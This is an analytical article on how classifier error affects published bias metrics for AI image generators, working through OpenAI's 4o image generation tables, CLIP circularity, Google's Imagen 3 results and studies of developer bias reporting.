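The audit's simpler result, the share of light skin, depends on a boundary that the test did not cover. Maurya and colleagues count steps 1 to 5 as light, but the three groups in their test divide at 3 and 6. For GPT-5 Image-mini, the light share falls from 97.9 percent of high-income portraits to 59.7 percent of low-income ones. The low-income portraits have an average rating of 5.1, so many of them are near the boundary. Maurya and colleagues acknowledge that photographs and generated faces differ in texture and lighting, and recommend testing the raters on generated images.

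*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* used a language model run by the company Aymara to judge whether each of 965 generated pictures showed a man. To check these judgments, a human rater labelled 140 of the pictures and agreed with the model on 135, or 96.4 percent, with a kappa of 0.92. The 95 percent interval for the agreement rate runs from about 92 to 98 percent, much narrower than Gupta and Brown's.

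The judge's question had only two answers, so "not a man" covered women, people of unclear gender, and pictures without a person. The judge and the human rater disagreed on five pictures, most of them ambiguous. If all five showed men whom the judge had not counted, the judge underestimated the share of men in the sample by 3.6 percentage points. Such cases are probably most common among welders and firefighters, so the reported figure of 93 percent men in stereotypically male jobs would be too low. The ranking of generators is less certain because the human rater saw only about 11 pictures from each.

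### When the auditor helps to make the pictures

The classifier and the generator sometimes share parts, which none of these checks accounts for. CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, and many generators use the text encoder to process prompts. FLUX.1-Dev uses one CLIP text encoder and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large uses two, and both generators also use another language model. If an auditor then labels the pictures with CLIP, the same learned representation of "a woman" helps to shape the face and to classify it. The face could match that representation better than it matches a viewer's idea of a woman.

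The steering method is tied even more closely to CLIP. To find the direction for "Black woman", the researchers take CLIP's encoding of a prompt that names the group and a profession, subtract its encoding of the same prompt without the group, and average the result over several professions. Shifting a prompt in this direction moves it toward CLIP's representation of the group, so classifying the resulting images with CLIP would be a poor test of the method. The researchers used FairFace instead, along with human raters who compared steered and unsteered pictures. Across 65 completed sessions, 88.5 percent of the raters' judgements favoured the steered picture as more diverse. These judgements confirm without a classifier that steering increased diversity, but they don't measure by how much.

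The shared encoder may have had little effect on the accuracy test. CLIP labelled 99.9 percent of faces correctly for gender, and FairFace, which neither generator uses, reached 99.7 percent.

GPT-5 mini also rated portraits from GPT-5 Image-mini, which raises a similar concern because two models from one developer may have learned the same associations. The measured income gap was largest for GPT-5 Image-mini, but Gemini's was almost as large and the two intervals overlap, so there is little sign that GPT-5 mini rated portraits from its own developer's model differently.

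An audit is most circular when the developer has also used its classifier to train the generator, rewarding the generator until the labels reach a target. Suppose 20 percent of the people a generator draws are women, and the developer retrains it until the classifier labels half of them as women. The generator can reach that target by drawing more women, or by giving men the smoother skin or longer hair that the classifier associates with women. If it ends up drawing 35 women and 65 men, and the classifier labels all the women and 15 of the men as women, the audit reports 50 percent women when viewers see 35 percent.

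Accuracy figures from before the retraining would not reveal the classifier's errors on the new pictures, and could not be used to correct the measured share, because the retraining created the pictures that the classifier gets wrong. A second classifier would help only if it relied on different features. The developer needs people to label a random sample of pictures from the retrained generator, and has to keep those labels out of any further training.

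## OpenAI's bias tables for image generators

In March 2025, OpenAI released 4o image generation, an image generator built into its GPT-4o model, and published an addendum to the model's system card, where a developer reports its safety tests. OpenAI concluded that the new generator shows less bias than its predecessor, DALL·E 3, "across all of our metrics". It based this conclusion on automatic labels for gender, race and skin tone.

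### The metrics and the results

OpenAI used prompts that leave these attributes open. Some describe one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and others describe a group, such as three construction workers. These are the shares of each label, in percent:

| Label | Individuals, DALL·E 3 | Individuals, 4o | Groups, DALL·E 3 | Groups, 4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86 | 79 | 61 | 56 |
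| Female | 14 | 21 | 35 | 44 |
| White | 90 | 67 | 81 | 64 |
| Black | 0 | 19 | 3 | 21 |
| East Asian | 7 | 2 | 13 | 4 |
| Indian | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Latino | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Middle Eastern | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Southeast Asian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light skin | 90 | 59 | 88 | 62 |
| Medium skin | 10 | 29 | 9 | 24 |
| Dark skin | 0 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Very dark skin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

OpenAI considers two other measures more useful than these shares. The first is the percentage of prompts that give more than one class when the generator runs them 20 times. A prompt that produces 19 men and one woman counts as "mixed", so the measure shows whether a generator ever departs from its usual choice. A generator with a 5 percent chance of drawing a woman on each run would score 64 percent, higher than either of OpenAI's generators scored for individuals.

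The second measure is Shannon entropy, which shows how evenly the labels spread over the classes. OpenAI describes a scale from 0 (everyone in one class) to 1 (equal shares). The usual formula on that scale, for k classes with shares p₁ to pₖ, is:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ k

Twenty men and no women give 0, 18 men and two women give 0.47, and ten of each give 1.

| Attribute and prompts | Mixed prompts, DALL·E 3 | Mixed prompts, 4o | Entropy, DALL·E 3 | Entropy, 4o |
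|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, individuals | 35% | 46% | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Gender, groups | 95% | 100% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Race, individuals | 52% | 85% | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Race, groups | 80% | 100% | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Skin tone, individuals | 61% | 96% | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Skin tone, groups | 89% | 100% | 0.26 | 0.61 |

OpenAI seems to have calculated entropy for each prompt and then averaged the results. The overall split of 86 percent men and 14 percent women for DALL·E 3 would give an entropy of 0.58, far above the reported 0.17. Averaging by prompt prevents prompts that skew male and prompts that skew female from cancelling each other out.

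### Which classifiers did OpenAI use?

OpenAI cites the FairFace paper in the heading of its race results and uses FairFace's seven race labels. It cites the Monk scale in the skin tone heading, but does not say which of the scale's ten steps count as light, medium, dark or very dark. The gender heading has no citation. FairFace also predicts gender, so OpenAI may have used it for both race and gender, or it may have borrowed only the race categories and applied them with another model.

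OpenAI gives no accuracy figure for any of these labels, although the same document does report accuracy for the filter that checks uploaded pictures for children.

Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo tested their classifier on photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests in *FairFace* (2019), using crowd workers' judgements as the reference labels. Averaged over the three sources, it recognised these shares of each race:

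| Race | Recognised |
|---|---|
| White | 92.8% |
| Black | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% |
| Indian | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6% |
| Latino | 24.7% |

If OpenAI's smaller race shares came from this classifier, they are too unreliable to read closely. The 5 percent of individuals labelled Latino could be a quarter of the true number, or could mostly be mislabelled White and Middle Eastern people.

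### One wrong label in twenty

The share of mixed prompts is extremely sensitive to classifier error. Suppose that every picture for a prompt shows a man, and the classifier labels each man as a woman with probability e, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 labels are right is (1 − e)²⁰, so the prompt looks mixed with probability:

1 − (1 − e)²⁰

The table shows the result for a generator that only ever draws men. The last column gives the average entropy over many such prompts.

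| Error rate on men | Prompts that look mixed | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 0.06 |
| 2% | 33% | 0.11 |
| 3% | 46% | 0.16 |
| Reported for DALL·E 3 | 35% | 0.17 |
| Reported for 4o | 46% | 0.27 |

Even if DALL·E 3's pictures had no variety at all, the errors of a 98 percent accurate classifier could therefore account for almost all of the prompts reported as mixed. The whole improvement from 35 to 46 percent could come from a rise in the classifier's error rate from 2.1 percent on DALL·E 3's pictures to 3.0 percent on the new generator's, a change that few audits could detect.

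Entropy is somewhat less sensitive to classifier errors. With an unlimited number of pictures per prompt, a 3 percent error rate would raise it from 0 to 0.19. With 20 pictures per prompt, the average would be 0.16, because more than half the prompts would have no misclassified pictures. Both figures are well below the 0.27 that OpenAI reports for 4o image generation.

This is a worst case, and the two generators cannot have drawn only men. If they had, a 3 percent error rate would have put 3 percent of people in the female class, but OpenAI's first table reports 14 and 21 percent. A more plausible version is that some prompts give only men and others give only women. FairFace mislabelled 1.3 percent of men and 11.7 percent of women in the generated pictures that Lyu and colleagues labelled by hand. At those rates, 23 percent of men-only prompts and 92 percent of women-only prompts would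 appear to give both men and women.

Suppose that 15 percent of DALL·E 3's prompts produce only women and the rest only men. The classifier would report 14 percent women, 33 percent mixed prompts and an average entropy of 0.13. OpenAI reports the same share of women and a mixed share two points higher. For 4o image generation, suppose the women-only share is 23 percent. The classifier would report 21 percent women, as OpenAI does, with 39 percent mixed prompts and an average entropy of 0.17. About six of the 11 points of improvement in the mixed share would then come from switching some prompts from all men to all women, even though no prompt produced both.

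How close this is to the truth depends on classifier accuracies that OpenAI has not published. FairFace mislabelled only about 0.3 percent of clear faces from newer generators, and at that rate just 6 percent of uniform prompts would look mixed. Errors also tend to cluster. If the classifier mislabels almost no one except firefighters in helmets, for example, its errors affect a few prompts and the rest still look uniform.

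Race labels have the same problem on a larger scale. If a generator drew only White people, and the classifier were as accurate as FairFace is on photographs of White people, 78 percent of prompts would look racially mixed. DALL·E 3's figure is lower, at 52 percent, so the classifier must have done better on its pictures, but an error rate of 3.6 percent could still explain all of its mixed prompts. Explaining the 85 percent for 4o image generation in the same way would take an error rate of 9 percent.

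Running each prompt more often makes the problem worse. With a 1 percent error rate, 18 percent of men-only prompts look mixed after 20 pictures and 63 percent after 100. OpenAI advises that resampling many times "will yield better results", but this reduces only the sampling error, not the effect of classifier error. Group prompts also make the problem worse because each picture gets several labels. If the classifier labels three people in each of 20 pictures, a 2 percent error rate makes 70 percent of men-only prompts look mixed. However, errors of that size could not produce an entropy of 0.82, so this objection does not undermine the group results for gender.

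Under a stricter rule, an auditor would call a prompt mixed only when at least three of its 20 pictures fell outside the main class. With a 2 percent error rate, fewer than 1 percent of uniform prompts would then be wrongly called mixed, but the auditor would usually miss a generator that draws one woman in 20 pictures.

### Is the new generator really more varied?

The changes in race and skin tone are too large for ordinary classifier error to explain. The share of people labelled light-skinned fell from 90 percent for DALL·E 3 to 59 percent for the new generator. If the true share was 90 percent for both, the classifier must have mislabelled about a third of the light-skinned people in the new generator's pictures as darker, but almost none in DALL·E 3's. Darker or warmer rendering could account for part of the fall. But the share labelled Black rose from 0 to 19 percent in the same evaluation,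 and FairFace mislabelled only 7 percent of White people in photographs.

The share of individuals labelled East Asian went the other way, falling from 7 to 2 percent, and in groups it fell from 13 to 4 percent. This change is probably also real, because if the true share among individuals had stayed the same, the classifier would have had to become less than a third as good at recognising East Asian people. OpenAI's claim of less bias on every metric holds for its two summary measures, but entropy does not measure which classes gain or lose share.

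The improvement for gender is less certain. The share of women among individuals rose by seven points, and the entropy of 0.27 is higher than the error rates above would produce alone, so 4o image generation probably does vary gender on some prompts. The true improvement could also be larger than the reported one. OpenAI describes photorealism as a new strength of the generator, and a classifier trained on photographs may make fewer mistakes on photorealistic faces. If so, more of DALL·E 3's 35 percent would be false variety.

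OpenAI also does not give the number of prompts, so readers cannot rule out chance as the cause of the 11-point difference between the two generators. If OpenAI used a different set of 50 prompts for each generator, the margin of error would be 19 points. Reducing it to 11 points would take about 150 prompts per generator, though usually fewer if both were tested on the same prompts.

Outside audits of DALL·E 3 reach different conclusions about gender. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorted occupations by the share of women among Finnish workers. In gender-balanced occupations, 3.2 percent of DALL·E 3's pictures showed women, against 48.4 percent for another generator, Ideogram. Even in occupations with more than 90 percent women, fewer than half of DALL·E 3's pictures showed women. These results support the male majority in OpenAI's table. But *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four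 text-to-image models* (2025) found that DALL·E 3 consistently favoured women for some professions, and Jin and colleagues ranked it best on gender in their comparison. Their finding that DALL·E 3's skin tone distribution was polarised agrees with OpenAI's.

OpenAI's earlier *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) is even harder to reconcile with the figure of 86 percent men. It reported that the generator by default tended to over-represent people who appear "White, female, and youthful". That finding came partly from pictures that early users had requested, and a request for a portrait of a fantasy heroine specifies a woman, unlike a request for "a doctor". OpenAI also later tuned ChatGPT, which rewrites users' requests before passing them to DALL·E 3, to describe more varied people. A different classifier or a different version of the generator could also have contributed to the discrepancy.

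In 2023 OpenAI tested this change on the rewritten text, checking whether ChatGPT added race and gender to the right prompts and in what proportions. The version it launched scored 64.0 on a relative scale, up from 60.8 before tuning. A version with a second rewriting step scored 77.1, but OpenAI decided against it because of speed and user experience. Counting words in a prompt avoids the errors of a face classifier, but it shows only what the generator was asked to draw.

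### Labels that never appear

OpenAI reports 0 percent "very dark" skin for both generators, on individuals and on groups. This could mean that neither generator produces people with very dark skin unless a user asks, or that the classifier almost never uses that label. For example, if 2 percent of the people had very dark skin and the classifier labelled one in five of them correctly and the rest "dark", the result would be 0.4 percent, which rounds to 0.

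The same doubt applies to the 0 percent for Southeast Asian people. At FairFace's accuracy of 37.6 percent, a true share of up to about 1.3 percent could round down to 0. If the classifier did no better than on news photographs, where it recognised 15.2 percent of Southeast Asian people, the true share could be above 3 percent.

An auditor can separate the two explanations by prompting for "a person with very dark skin", checking by eye that the pictures match the prompt, and counting how often the classifier returns the label. Google's results include a weaker check. *Imagen 3* reports that the darkest group (Monk steps 9 and 10) made up 0 percent of Imagen 2's pictures of professions but 0.8 percent of its pictures from more general prompts, so Google's classifier was at least able to return the label.

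### The score for historical accuracy

OpenAI also tested for the opposite fault, demographic variety when the prompt implies specific attributes. Its examples are "The founding fathers" and "A stereotypical Indian person". The score is the percentage of cases in which the labels match the expected attributes. It rose from 92 percent for DALL·E 3 to 97 percent for 4o image generation. OpenAI describes the test as saturated, meaning the generator has little room to improve on it.

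Classifier accuracy limits this score. If a generator draws the right person with probability g, the classifier recognises that person with probability a, and it gives a wrongly drawn person the expected label with probability b, then:

score = g·a + (1 − g)·b

A perfect generator has g = 1, so its score is a. The 97 percent could come from a perfect generator and a classifier that is wrong 3 percent of the time, or the reverse. If the classifier had FairFace's accuracy on photographs, a perfect generator would score about 93 percent on White historical figures and 61 percent on Indian people. OpenAI's classifier must have been much more accurate on these prompts, perhaps because a "stereotypical" person is easy to recognise.

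The same kind of classification error can therefore make the generator look better in one table and worse in another. If a White man is mislabelled as Latino, the results for "a doctor" appear more diverse, while those for "the founding fathers" appear less historically accurate.

The test could also have shown how many prompts look mixed because of classifier error. OpenAI says these prompts should produce mixed results 0 percent of the time and an entropy of 0, but it publishes neither measured value. If 3 percent of the labels were wrong and the errors were spread evenly, 46 percent of the prompts would look mixed. The measured share of mixed prompts would have given readers a baseline for the diversity results, although it would also include some errors made by the generator.

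### What developers publish

OpenAI planned to track its progress with both diversity measures, but its later documents on image generation do not report them. Its April *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 covers the blocking of harmful pictures, biological risks and the marking of images as AI-generated, but contains no demographic shares. The September *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) contains none either.

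OpenAI reported 67 percent White individuals for the first version of the generator. In Balestri's audit of the next version, GPT Image 1.5, DeepFace labelled 96.9 percent of the faces as white. Balestri used different prompts and a different classifier, so the difference could come from either of those or from a change in the generator. Repeating OpenAI's evaluation on the newer version would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

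OpenAI uses better statistical practices in the September card. It warns that "automated policy labels may contain errors" and tests differences between generators with McNemar's test, which compares two systems on the same prompts by counting only the prompts where they differ. The test would suit the 2025 gender results. Suppose OpenAI had used 100 prompts, of which 20 were mixed only with 4o image generation and nine only with DALL·E 3. The p-value would be about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, before any allowance for classifier error.

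Google published more detail than OpenAI in its report on *Imagen 3*. It calls its labels "perceived" age, gender and skin tone, prints the Monk steps in each skin tone group, and had a separate team repeat the evaluation on prompts that the developers had not used. The second team's results for professions were:

| Label | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Monk steps 1–3 | 71% | 59% |
| Monk steps 4–6 | 24% | 27% |
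| Monk steps 7–8 | 5% | 13% |
| Monk steps 9–10 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Under 35, of people perceived as feminine | 94% | 86% |
| Under 35, of people perceived as masculine | 64% | 60% |

Google doesn't report its classifiers' accuracy either. Its measure, the share of single-gender prompts, is the reverse of OpenAI's and has the same weakness, but its fall from 50 to 15 percent is much larger than OpenAI's change. If Google also used 20 pictures per prompt, the classifiers' error rate would have to rise from 3.4 to 8.9 percent to produce that fall alone.

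In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, most of them not about image generators. Each report was scored from 0 to 3 on several social impacts. A 1 means a vague mention, a 2 means concrete results with little about the method, and a 3 means enough detail to understand the results. On bias, Google averaged 2.0, OpenAI 1.47 and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, 0. By these definitions, OpenAI's 2025 tables would probably earn a 2.

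Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting on bias has declined. Its average fell from 1.5 among models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. The average was higher in the latest quarter of their data, at 1.09 over 11 models, and the mix of developers changes from quarter to quarter, but they also found declines within single companies, including Google, Meta and Anthropic. In one of their ten interviews, an employee of a for-profit developer blamed the political climate and said of bias, "it's something we downplay". The employee added that companies often run evaluations only if they help to sell the product or regulation requires them.

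Reuel and colleagues gave evaluations by outsiders an average score of 2.64 for detail across all topics, against 0.77 for evaluations by developers. They scored only what a report discloses, without judging whether its method was sound. A bias table could therefore score well even if nobody had tested its classifier on generated images.

### A voluntary standard for measurement error

In its Generative AI Profile of July 2024, NIST suggests that organisations "create measurement error models for pre-deployment metrics" to demonstrate construct validity, and that they estimate and document any bias or variance in those metrics. OpenAI's tables lack this information. The profile is voluntary and gives no method for doing this, and NIST elsewhere lists how evaluators should establish construct validity as an open question.

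For OpenAI's gender results, such a model could consist of just the classifier's error rates for men and women on each generator's pictures, and the percentage of mixed prompts those errors alone would produce. Measuring the error rates takes the most work, because small errors change the metric so much. An auditor who checked 150 pictures of men and found no mistakes could rule out only error rates above about 2 percent, and at 2 percent a third of men-only prompts look mixed. Estimating a 2 percent error rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 hand-labelled pictures of men from each generator.

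An auditor could save work by checking only the few pictures outside each mixed prompt's main class, since those are what make the prompt count as mixed. If a typical mixed prompt had three of them, the 46 mixed prompts in a set of 100 would require checking about 140 of the 2,000 pictures. The auditor would also need to check a sample from the prompts that seem uniform, in case the classifier had labelled the only woman among 20 engineers as a man.
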